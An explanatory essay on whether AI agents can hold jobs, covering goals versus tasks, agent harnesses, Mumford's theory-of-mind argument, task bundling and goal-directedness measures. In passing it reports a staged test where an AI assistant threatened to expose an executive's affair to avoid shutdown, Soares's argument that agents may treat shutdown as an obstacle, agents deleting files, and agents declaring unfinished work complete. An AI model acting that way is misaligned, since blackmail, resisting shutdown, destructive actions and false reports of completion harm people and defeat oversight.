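# Whether AI systems can be given agency: completing tasks, pursuing goals and holding a job

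## Tasks, goals and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model, a program trained to produce text, that runs in a loop, choosing an action such as opening a file or sending a message, receiving the result, and choosing again. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and carry out research, and agents complete many of these assignments well. Holding a job differs from completing assignments because an employee is responsible for an outcome for weeks or months, often unsupervised, while working with people who change their minds.

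The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?*, a magazine article from early 2026, illustrates the difference between doing work and doing a job with a lawyer who is ready to settle a trust case between siblings when the client decides to go to court instead. The draft settlement is now useless, however well written, but the lawyer must still serve the client and work out what that now involves.

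Lawyers' professional rules distinguish between setting goals and carrying them out. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct*, the client decides the objectives, including whether to settle, and the lawyer consults the client about the means. The State Bar of Michigan adds that the client may accept an offer even if the lawyer thinks it undervalues the claim. Under the Minnesota rules, a client may also authorise particular steps in advance and can revoke that authority at any time. The lawyer can rely on it only while circumstances have not materially changed, and so has to notice when they have.

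Drafting the settlement is a task, a piece of work with a stated end product, which a reviewer can judge by whether that product is right. Serving the client is a goal, an outcome to bring about by whatever steps are necessary, even if circumstances change. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, defines a task in nearly the same way, as a desired end state with a checkable completion criterion. Goals often lack such a criterion; for example, no test on the day the case closes will show whether the client was well served.

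The horizon of a piece of work is its length. Chen and colleagues measure it in steps, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures it in the hours a skilled human would need. A lawyer might need a day to draft a settlement and a year to prepare and try a case.

Autonomy is how long and how freely a system acts without human intervention. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, measured it in the company's programming agent, Claude Code, by timing how long the agent ran before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from a threshold of under 25 minutes the previous autumn. METR had meanwhile estimated that one of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5, could complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours, with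 a 50% success rate. These figures, now old, do not conflict, because METR measured how difficult a task the model could complete, while Anthropic measured how long people let the agent run. The longest runs also lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that autonomy is limited by users' trust and habits as well as by the model's ability.

An AI system can act autonomously yet pursue its goal poorly. When Anthropic let a Claude model run an office vending business, the model set prices and ordered stock by itself, but it also gave goods away. The Argument cites this as autonomous behaviour that neglected profit.

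Agency is the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals. Computer scientists have disagreed about whose goals these must be. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. Franklin and Graesser (1997) described a system acting "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) required only that agents meet the objectives they were designed for. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look for goal-directed action under limited external control and do not require humanlike mental states. Their approach is more useful for judging a worker, because people can have agency while pursuing someone else's objective, as lawyers do.

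### Three questions about agency

Discussions of AI agency often treat three questions as one, though their answers can differ: whether a system can act, whether it keeps to a goal someone gave it, and whether it sets its own goals.

An AI system's ability to act depends on its tools and permissions as well as its skill. A financial program that recommends trades has less effect on the world than one that executes them, even if both use the same model. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November, which show that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. Agents can clearly act, but their performance varies greatly between similar kinds of work.

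An agent keeps to a goal if it continues to pursue it despite distractions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested this in small mazes. When the agent needed a key to get through a door, it handled the key reliably. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. Although the maze was simpler, the agent performed slightly worse, and its routes differed markedly from those it took with no key present. The researchers conjecture that associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, compete with the goal in the instructions. Small mazes are very different from offices, but the result shows that irrelevant objects can influence an agent's path even when it completes the task.

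Some experiments have looked for goals that nobody assigned. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), researchers ran agents without giving them a task. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 models set themselves projects in all six runs, and agents built on Anthropic's Opus model turned to philosophical inquiry in all three. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent designed to write its own tasks and then attempt them, though a user can also supply prompts and feedback. Models can generate goals, but *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that their choices differ from people's. The uniform behaviour within each model family looks more like a product of training than ambition, and choosing a project when given no task is weak evidence that a system would stick with it.

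Developers mostly do not want their products to have goals of their own. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, limits them to goals that their instructions entail. It rules out self-preservation, gathering resources and earning revenue for OpenAI as independent goals. OpenAI still listed this rule among its public commitments when it described its approach in March 2026.

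The same document gives the model considerable latitude in how it pursues a goal. The user and model are to agree on a scope that covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, how much it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, about a business trip to London, the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and asks for confirmation before it books anything. OpenAI compares the model to a "conscientious employee" who may push back but respects the user's final decision. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say, but it must not message the colleague on its own initiative.

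Employment needs much the same mixture. A worker mostly has to keep to a goal that someone else has set, with a limited power to set further goals in its service. For example, a client wants to win in court, and the lawyer decides that this means finding a witness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity is less helpful here, because its top level combines interpreting vague objectives, which an employer needs every day, with generating new goals without limit, which an employer may never want. The lower levels run from pursuing a single goal directly to breaking a goal into parts and balancing them.

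### How a language model becomes an agent

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its numerical settings until it is good at predicting what comes next. Further training makes its output more useful, for example for answering questions. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces more tokens. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself, so developers surround it with software, known as a harness or scaffold, that carries out actions for it.

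*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The harness assembles a prompt containing general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model can reply with a message to the user or a request to use a tool. Here it requests a command that displays the README. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model produces a message such as "I added a diagram" instead of another tool request, ending its turn and letting the user reply. If the user replies that the diagram is missing a component,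 the harness adds the reply to the history and the loop starts again.

The model receives the assigned goal as part of this text on each pass, and it also has whatever tendencies training has left in it. In the basic loop, the agent stops when the model outputs a message that the work is done, whether or not it is, unless the harness includes a separate check. The failures that Chen and colleagues list include declaring half-finished software complete.

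They also find that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete, since the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of model and harness tested. An employer who buys the model and builds a different harness may get noticeably better or worse results. Harnesses also differ in how they handle memory, and developers train models for long tasks in different ways.

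### Steps, context and memory

Descriptions of "long-running" agents often mix up three properties that Chen and colleagues separate. The number of steps is a property of the task, while the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, is a property of the model. Lasting memory, which keeps information from one session available in a later one, is a property of the whole system. In the lawyer's office, these would be the length of the case, the number of papers that fit on the desk, and the filing cabinet.

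Context window size, task length and lasting memory can vary independently. An agent with a small context window can work through a very long task if its harness keeps summarising what has happened. An agent with a very large window has no lasting memory if every session starts blank. A chatbot that stores a user's preferences has lasting memory even if it only answers questions one at a time.

When a conversation in Codex grows past a set number of tokens, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, a step that Bolin calls compaction. This lets the work continue, but the summary can leave out information the agent needs later. If it kept the instruction "draft the settlement" but dropped the client's reasons for wanting to settle, the agent would have trouble adjusting when those reasons changed.

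Companies' claims about endurance often cover more than one of these properties. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, stays focused across millions of tokens and improves its output by using its own notes. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* adds that the model applies a user's context and preferences throughout tasks that take days, where earlier models might have lost track. A buyer would want to know how much of this comes from the model and how much from the notes, and whether the notes carry over to a new session.

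### What an evaluator has to judge

The evaluator first asks whether the system is pursuing a goal at all. An agent that follows a familiar sequence of steps will look purposeful as long as those steps happen to lead to the right place. Changing the circumstances helps to distinguish pursuing a goal from following steps. A system that keeps polishing the settlement after the client has chosen a trial was only doing the task. Researchers have also proposed formal measures of goal-directedness, the degree to which a tendency to bring about some outcome explains a system's behaviour.

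METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time the work takes a human. The choice of rate matters to an employer, who may have little use for work that is wrong half the time.

An agent with a long time horizon may still fail to keep the right goal through weeks of work and changes of plan. It may gradually depart from its original goal, which researchers call goal drift, or fail to adjust when the people it works for want something new. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, about 5% came from users changing the requirements partway through. Those users told the agent what they wanted, but in many jobs workers have to find out for themselves.

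Understanding other people therefore needs to be tested separately. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to use this to predict what they will do. For example, when a client abandons a settlement, the lawyer's next move depends on whether the client thinks the offer is too low or is furious with a brother. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 definition of an agent, which includes "social ability". Theory of mind goes well beyond this social ability, which requires only that agents interact through some kind of communication language.

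An evaluator can only then estimate how much of a job the system does. Adding up the tasks it can complete overstates this if someone else has to choose those tasks, check the results and notice when the plan no longer fits. An agent might draft the settlement, the court papers and every letter in a case while a human lawyer still spends the week dealing with the client, and the estimate should include those hours.

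## The argument that a job requires agency and theory of mind

David Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, argues that a language model sent into a business to do an employee's work will need both agency and theory of mind. Mumford is a mathematician who turned to computer vision, and he draws on child psychology and brain anatomy to make the case. He does not number his premises, but there are five:

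1. An employee acts in the real world, whereas language models have mostly answered questions.
2. Employees plan jointly with other people, so each person's plans have to fit with everyone else's.
3. Joint planning requires theory of mind, because planners have to understand that their colleagues have thoughts, plans and emotions of their own.
4. Humans acquire these abilities over some twenty years, through practice and mistakes.
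5. Reading about society, however widely, does not replace that practice.

He concludes that language models lack something an employee needs, and that developers would have to supply it through long training among people.

The argument also needs a principle that makes facts about children relevant to software, and it takes one from David Marr's book *Vision*. Marr held that brains and AI systems have to solve the same problems, so one theory of the computation can cover both.

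### The evidence from child development

Mumford judges theory of mind by how well children play together, so he doesn't have to settle whether anyone is conscious. Psychologists describe six stages of play, from unoccupied and solitary play to cooperative play, in which children share an aim and take different roles. Mumford regards cooperative play as essentially the same skill as working with colleagues to please a boss. The comparison is loose, since children can leave a game that is going badly, while employees usually have to keep working with the colleagues they have.

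Children begin to understand at about four or five that other people have beliefs and desires different from their own. Mumford takes this age from a ChatGPT answer, though psychologists have long reported much the same. Around then, children also form episodic memories, or memories of sequences of events that happened to them, and start to imagine future events. A five-year-old still cannot build a plan out of smaller plans or prepare alternatives in case something goes wrong halfway. Those skills mature in adolescence.

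The anatomical evidence centres on the frontal lobe, which makes up about 35% of the human cortex. The area at its very front handles planning, but the exact roles of its parts, such as managing sub-goals or choosing between plans, are more conjectural. Long nerve fibres connect the frontal lobe to the areas that process vision, hearing and touch, and they work properly only once they are insulated with myelin. Myelin forms quickly in the first five years and again in adolescence, which is also when children's planning improves. The default mode network, a group of connected brain areas active when people think about their past, future or relationships, also reaches key stages around age five and in adolescence.

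The timing fits, but much else about children changes at those ages. The evidence also does not separate practice from physical growth. If teenagers plan better than five-year-olds partly because their brains have matured physically, then some of the twenty years is time spent growing, which software would not need.

### One model, many apprentices

Mumford proposes a design named after Shesha, a many-headed serpent in Hindu mythology. A single language model forms the body, and each head is an agent with its own job in its own workplace. The model represents the world, roughly as the back of the human cortex does, and each head chooses actions, like a frontal lobe. Links between the body and the heads would act as the brain's default mode network does.

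Each head would start as an apprentice. It would learn its co-workers' jobs and personalities in detail and keep a full record of its dealings with them, especially its own mistakes. In a law office, the apprentice might learn that a particular client agrees to everything on the phone but has second thoughts by the weekend.

Mumford admits that finding training data may be the biggest obstacle. Game-playing programs learned by playing against themselves, and robots could learn from simulations or from videos of people at work. The nearest thing to a simulation of social situations is the novel, but he is unsure whether novels could serve as training data. Language models have already trained on a lot of fiction, so any further benefit would probably require using it differently, for example by having an agent play a character's part and judging its choices.

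He bases his claim that something is missing on agents that people have already tried. Users gave OpenClaw, a personal assistant program, access to their email and files. It was mostly helpful, but it sometimes deleted important files or answered emails in the wrong tone. He also cites the office shop that Anthropic let a Claude model run.

Another of Mumford's examples fits the argument less well. In a staged test by Anthropic, an AI office assistant found planted emails showing that the chief executive was having an affair. When it learned it would be turned off, it threatened to reveal the affair. Blackmail works only on someone who would give something up to keep a secret, so the system had apparently worked out what another person wanted. But it lacked any restraint in using that knowledge. An employer needs a worker to have both understanding and restraint, and the five premises cover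 only understanding. Mumford treats restraint as a separate worry, that AI agents will have power without any drive to nurture or protect.

### Goal pursuit as a warning sign

An article in The Argument, published five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, reaches a similar conclusion without drawing on psychology. It claims that AIs complete tasks while humans pursue goals, and that people should treat it as a "warning light" when AIs can pursue goals in their field.

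The article offers this argument as an improvement on two common ways of guessing which jobs are at risk. Some people look for work that needs supposedly human qualities, such as taste or inspiration, and assume that AI will do the rest. Others count the tasks that AI can do. But there are still lawyers and radiologists, even though AI has passed the bar exam and can read medical scans. Making a task cheaper can even increase demand for the people who used to do it. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling services.

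Companies also have to spend heavily on describing their processes and reorganising staff before they can hand complex work to an AI system. The Argument expects few of them to do so until agents reliably keep to their goals, and notes that agents in one test of professional work succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

This version sets a lower standard than Mumford's. A shop agent that kept making a profit as prices and customers changed would meet The Argument's standard even if it had no idea what anyone was thinking. In a job like the lawyer's, the two standards are similar, because the goal is whatever the client now wants.

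Goal pursuit may come too late to serve as a warning, though, because people who sell individual tasks can evidently lose work to a system that only completes tasks. The Argument cites research that found a 16% fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. This happened while, by the article's account, AIs could only complete tasks. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared how people use ChatGPT with the work that clients post on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. In the two years from early 2023, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. The researchers, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, suggest that clients may now draft blog posts and product descriptions with ChatGPT themselves.

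### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Mumford and The Argument picture an AI system taking over a job largely unchanged. Many economists instead see a job as a bundle of tasks that an employer has combined and can separate. Chin and colleagues trace this view to papers by Rosen in 1978 and by Becker and Murphy in 1992. Dividing work more finely lets people specialise but requires more coordination, and this trade-off determines where one job ends and the next begins. If AI changes either side of the trade-off, employers may group tasks into jobs differently.

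In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of how firms might give part of a job to AI. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. The firm can give the three middle steps to AI as a single chain, with a person checking only the finished report, while the data scientist still defines the question and presents the findings.

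Because a person checks only once per chain of steps, a firm can save human time by giving the AI an extra step, even one that a person could do faster than they could check it separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a report takes 20 minutes, that the AI succeeds nine times out of ten at each step, and that every failure means another attempt and another check. If the AI only drafts the report, the firm uses about 22 minutes of human time on average (20 ÷ 0.9). If the AI also does the analysis, the chance that both steps succeed falls to 81%, and the average rises to about 25 minutes (20 ÷ 0.81). Handing over the analysis adds less than three minutes, so the firm would do it even if an analyst could do the work in ten minutes and would need longer than that to check it separately.

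Demirer and colleagues found signs of such chains in data on how people use Anthropic's models. The steps that AI carries out are next to each other in a workflow more often than chance would produce. When similar steps appear in different workflows, AI is also more likely to do the ones whose neighbouring steps it does. The researchers had to use a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order, but the patterns also appeared in business processes that practitioners had documented.

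On this view, an employer may never need to ask whether an AI system could be a data scientist, because software can fetch data and draft a report without being taught to cooperate with others.

The best reply is that some bundles of tasks are costly to split. Every new boundary between jobs requires a hand-off, and Demirer and colleagues connect the cost of hand-offs with tacit and social knowledge. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, point out that labour markets price jobs, not tasks, so the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to separate a task from the rest. According to a summary of a talk by Garicano, published by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, the reasons tasks stay bundled include a need to synchronise actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and outcomes that an employer can only measure jointly. Radiologists, for example, talk to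 patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. Their specialty is hiring at record levels, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace them.

The lawyer's job also looks like a strong bundle, because something the client mentions in passing may change the draft, and a drafter who was not in the room would miss it. But AI might weaken such bundles without doing any of the tasks in them. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) shows in a model that AI can change how tasks are grouped into jobs merely by reducing the context lost when work passes between workers. An accurate record of every client meeting might do this in a law firm. Demirer and colleagues find that better AI could make jobs either broader or narrower, and their theory does not predict which.

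Upwork postings give a little evidence that work related to AI is broader. Chin and colleagues found that AI-related postings asked for slightly more tasks on average than others, and more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before. These postings also had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than those for other work of the same kind posted in the same month. However, freelance clients have already divided their work into projects, so Upwork is a poor source of evidence on the continuing responsibilities that connect the tasks in an employee's job.

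The task-bundle view seriously weakens Mumford's argument as a forecast of employment, since firms can cut jobs without ever hiring an artificial employee. It is a weaker objection to his account of what holding a job requires, because in the data scientist's case a human still decides what the business needs to know and deals with the people who asked.

### Services without a unified agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler raises the more radical objection that AI could do any kind of work without a unified agent. He describes a growing range of AI services, each of which delivers a bounded result with bounded resources and time. No single service needs every ability, but together they could cover any task, because one of the services would be developing new ones.

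Drexler was mainly arguing against the idea that AI development leads naturally to a single, self-modifying agent with goals of its own. His scheme readily allows agents that do limited jobs, but it challenges Mumford on where the abilities have to be. In a law office, one service could draft documents, another could track deadlines, and another could predict how a client would react to a letter, with a human lawyer choosing among the results. Drexler cites predictive models of human preferences as one component that developers can build and test separately. A worker would then consult such a model for social understanding, much like a legal database.

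Drexler has turned out to be partly right. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services instead of one inscrutable agent. But many of those services are now agents, as the title of Clark's newsletter suggests.

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who restrict themselves to tools will lose to people who use agents. His reason is that a system that can choose its own actions can also choose what data to collect and how to use its memory or outside software, which makes it more capable as well as more useful. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, says that Drexler writes little about when people would want agents. Drexler does accept that people will want systems that plan and act in the world, and that there is no clear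 line between safe services and unsafe agents.

The main issue is coordination, which Drexler treats as one more service. When the client abandons the settlement, the drafting service will keep producing settlements until somebody stops it and orders different work. A human who does that still has the job, but software that does it for months, through several changes of plan, is pursuing a goal in the sense that matters to an employer, whatever its developers call it. Drexler expects humans to keep making strategic decisions, because speed matters less there and people can evaluate the advice they get. In that case, the lawyer would keep the job and have a great deal of help from AI services.

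His view is still useful to buyers because it suggests that only a small part of a system may need to pursue the goal. A buyer can ask which part that is and test it most thoroughly.

### Whether joint planning needs theory of mind

Agency and theory of mind can come apart. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

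- representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it
- having goals
- estimating the value of possible actions
- choosing between them
- planning and monitoring a sequence of actions
- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all this without outside control.

A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and responds to dust has several of these capacities in modest form. Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher, place joint planning and theory of mind among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. An agent that repairs servers overnight could have a good deal of agency without needing to infer what anyone thinks.

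Even work with other people does not always require theory of mind. Train drivers and signallers coordinate closely by following rules, without having to consider each other's mood. Office calendars, forms and approval procedures serve a similar purpose, and an employer could add more of them around an AI agent. This is the strongest objection to the claim that joint planning requires theory of mind, and it succeeds for routine work.

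However, rules are not enough when something unexpected happens or when people leave the important part unsaid. A client who agrees to a settlement in a flat voice has followed the procedure, but a good lawyer would still ask another question before sending the papers. How much theory of mind a job needs therefore depends on how much people leave for others to work out. An employer can estimate this before testing an AI system by looking at how often the person now in the job has to ask what somebody meant.

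An AI agent might acquire theory of mind without sharing human feelings. Mumford expects AI agents to read emotions without having any. Researchers are trying to build systems that infer people's beliefs and preferences from their choices. Chai and Railton note that behaviour rarely reveals which beliefs and preferences a person has, since many combinations would explain the same choice. Humans face this problem with each other too, and still make agreements and keep friends, though their similar bodies and upbringings help them imagine each other's states of mind.

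### Other routes to the same abilities

Humans need twenty years, but AI systems may not. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Chai and Railton report that its developers argued it played better as they removed human input. Marr's principle allows for this kind of difference. If a brain and a computer can solve the same problem in different materials, then the growth of myelin in the brain is weak evidence about how a computer must develop.

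Drexler warns that human learning can be a "profoundly misleading" model for AI. People learn individually and cannot copy what they know into someone else. Developers can collect the experience of many copies of an AI agent, train on all of it centrally, test the improved version and distribute it as a download. The time needed to gather experience falls in proportion to the number of copies, so a thousand office agents would together accumulate twenty years of it in about a week. Drexler's example is self-driving cars, which improve through a central programme that uses data from the whole fleet, and a car that learned only from its own journeys could not compete.

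Chess and driving give clearer feedback than office life. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, whereas a tactless email may have no visible effect until a colleague declines to help three months later. Drexler acknowledges that pooling experience works best when agents have similar tasks. A thousand agents might learn a lot about how clients generally behave, but not why a particular client fell out with a brother. Confidentiality would also restrict what they could share, especially in a law firm. Pooled experience might therefore replace much of what a person learns in childhood, but an agent would still have to learn about its own workplace on arrival. Mumford's design could accommodate this, because all the heads share one model, but he does not specify how much one head would learn from another's mistakes.

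Chai and Railton agree with Mumford that reading is not enough. They hold that an agent able to deal with particular situations and people needs much more than a statistical model of text, even a vast one with access to the web. This is harder to apply to current agents, because they can also learn by acting and seeing what happens, and some can adapt while in use. Mumford may be right about reading and still be describing a kind of system that developers have started to leave behind. It is unclear whether the practice agents now get includes enough dealings with people.

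### Whether deep learning can plan

Mumford also doubts that deep learning, the method behind language models, is suited to planning, by which he means choosing a sequence of actions. He suggests that JEPA, a design from the AI researcher Yann LeCun that predicts the results of actions, might do better. But JEPA is also a form of deep learning, since it trains neural networks on data, so his doubt makes more sense if it is about language models in particular.

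In that form, the argument is an empirical claim, and the evidence already counts against a strong version of it. The two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents have finished unaided involve choosing and ordering many actions, and changing the order when something fails. A defender of Mumford could answer that an agent may finish such tasks by choosing one sensible step after another, without planning far ahead. It would then do worse on work where an early choice limits what is possible weeks later, such as deciding which witnesses to call. When Chai and Railton updated their paper in July 2026, they still considered it an open question how far larger models alone would produce reliable planning over long periods.

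### Which premises evidence can decide

Whether a job involves acting in the world or planning with others is a fact about the job. An employer can learn it by watching the people who do the job now, but tests of AI systems cannot show it. Nothing about software will change how long children take to grow up, either.

Researchers can test the claim that joint planning requires theory of mind by measuring how well different agents infer what people believe and want, then checking whether the weaker ones also do worse in teams where colleagues leave things unsaid. If they do just as well, either the claim is wrong or the inference tests don't measure the skill that colleagues rely on.

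An employer could test whether an agent needs practice by comparing two copies of it. One would work with a team for a month and keep its records, while the other would start fresh with the same written instructions and files. If both then handled a change of plan equally well, the month of practice would have added little. A large difference would support Mumford, at least for that workplace, and the employer would also learn how much it would lose by switching to another supplier's agent.

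If an agent held a demanding job for a year without any apprenticeship, that would refute the claim that one is necessary. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the cause might be a lack of social practice, but it might equally be poor memory, a badly built harness or a model that cannot plan that far ahead.

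## How to test whether a system is pursuing a goal

After the fact, an observer can describe almost anything a system did as what it was trying to do, so an evaluator needs a standard for when that description is justified. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people may treat something as having beliefs and goals when this helps them predict its behaviour, whatever happens inside it. He called this taking the intentional stance. Someone playing a chess program can predict that it will protect its queen by assuming it wants to win, without knowing its code, whereas supposing that a stone wants to reach the ground does not make its fall easier to predict.

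The standard is harder to apply when two goals predict the same behaviour. In the trust case, producing a settlement and serving the client predict the same behaviour until the client chooses a trial. An evaluator therefore has to find or create situations in which the possible explanations predict different behaviour.

### Wanting an outcome and reaching it

In 2023 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, gave a similar account of what it means for an AI system to want something. In his "behaviourist" sense, a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering towards it from many starting points and past many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about whether the system has feelings. An ordinary blender does not want to blend apples, but people might start to say it did if it threw out the oranges someone had put in it and went to the pantry for apples.

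Soares claims that wanting, in this sense, is more or less the same thing as succeeding at long tasks. Nobody can fully plan a year-long lawsuit in advance, because witnesses withdraw and judges make unexpected rulings, so whoever wins has to keep finding new ways to reach the same goal. He adds that a system's goal may not be the one its developers trained it to pursue or its users asked for, and that a system skilled at removing obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

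Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a model can be good at working out which action would best achieve an outcome without wanting that outcome. Software can ask the model again whenever something changes, and the new answer will take the change into account. If the user names a different outcome, the same model will work towards that one. People can control what the system pursues by changing the prompt, whereas many arguments about AI risk assume that they cannot. Others in the discussion pointed out that corporations achieve long-term goals even though their parts may not want those goals. They also noted that a chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop its opponent from overturning the board.

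Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the system. The agent loop described earlier repeatedly asks a model Christiano's question, so the model and harness together may want something in Soares's sense even if the model alone does not. It also matters, both for safety and for the lawyer's client, whether the system changes course when its instructions change.

Soares's claim is close to true by definition for work full of surprises, because he defines wanting as the ability to get past them. Evidence can still show how far that ability extends. The chess program can deal with every obstacle on the board but can't handle any outside the game. Similarly, an agent that recovers well from software errors may not be able to cope when a colleague stops replying.

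### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In its simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and then goes left or right. The mouse might, for instance, go towards the cheese 80% of the time.

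The evaluator first names a decision (which way to go) and a possible goal (getting the cheese). For each level of success that the mouse could have, the evaluator then works out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This allows for mice that pursue cheese incompetently, and it assumes nothing about them beyond their success rate. Finally, the evaluator finds which of these model behaviours best predicts the real mouse, and subtracts the accuracy of a random guess:

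MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(D | S) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here m is a model behaviour, D is a decision, S is what the mouse knows when it decides, and n is the number of options. Σ sums over the decisions, and E averages over what the mouse actually does. The best model of this mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess between two options gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

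The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so raw scores from different jobs are not comparable. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The evaluator has to check separately whether a high-scoring system is pursuing the outcome or avoiding it.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. Scores fell as the researchers made the agent's moves more random. Scores also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, even though the agent still played perfectly, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. Similarly, if nearly any reasonable sequence of actions in an office would have settled the case, settling it is little evidence of what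 the agent was pursuing.

The score also depends on which outcome the evaluator chooses. Any system that behaves consistently is perfectly directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it produces would be uninformative. An evaluator who overlooks the outcome the system is really pursuing may get a misleadingly low score. The calculation requires running alternative behaviours in the same environment, and it may take too much computing power for anything as complicated as a workplace.

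Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no refinement will make a measure of goal-directedness such as MEG objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse searching for cheese may look the same as one wandering about. MEG gives the mouse a score of zero in that case, since nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that every possible behaviour would score zero, so the score does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. They also point out that a mouse heading for the cheese might want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. With two mice competing, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

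They conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, so it depends on the model as well as the system. An employer can still use the score, because the employer needs a model that predicts what an agent will do next month. Identifying the exact goal is a bigger problem in practice. An evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by replacing the cheese with other food, or the settlement with a trial, but cannot test every possible description of the goal.

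### Measuring how much of its ability a system uses

An agent may fail because it lacks skill or because it does not apply the skill it has, and MEG does not separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure that does. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as follows:

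GD = (R − R₀) ÷ (R* − R₀)

R is the system's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score from random actions, and R* is the best average score that a system with the same abilities could get. Suppose random actions score 20, the system's separate skills predict a best score of 80, and it actually scores 50. Then GD is (50 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or 0.5, which means the system achieved half of the improvement over chance that its skills made possible. A weaker system that scores 45, the best its skills predict, would have a GD of 1. An employer would want to know both the score and the GD, because the first system does better work even though the second makes fuller use of its abilities.

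The tasks involved three to five toy blocks of different heights. The model could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement contained random error. In one task, it had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In another, the researchers supplied the heights and the model had to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible. In a third, it also had to build those towers, while one in five of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared as distractions. The last task combined all of these requirements, including the measuring.

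To estimate R*, the researchers tested each skill alone. For the two-block tower, they asked the model only to find the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of the same size but always stacked the two blocks it had measured as tallest.

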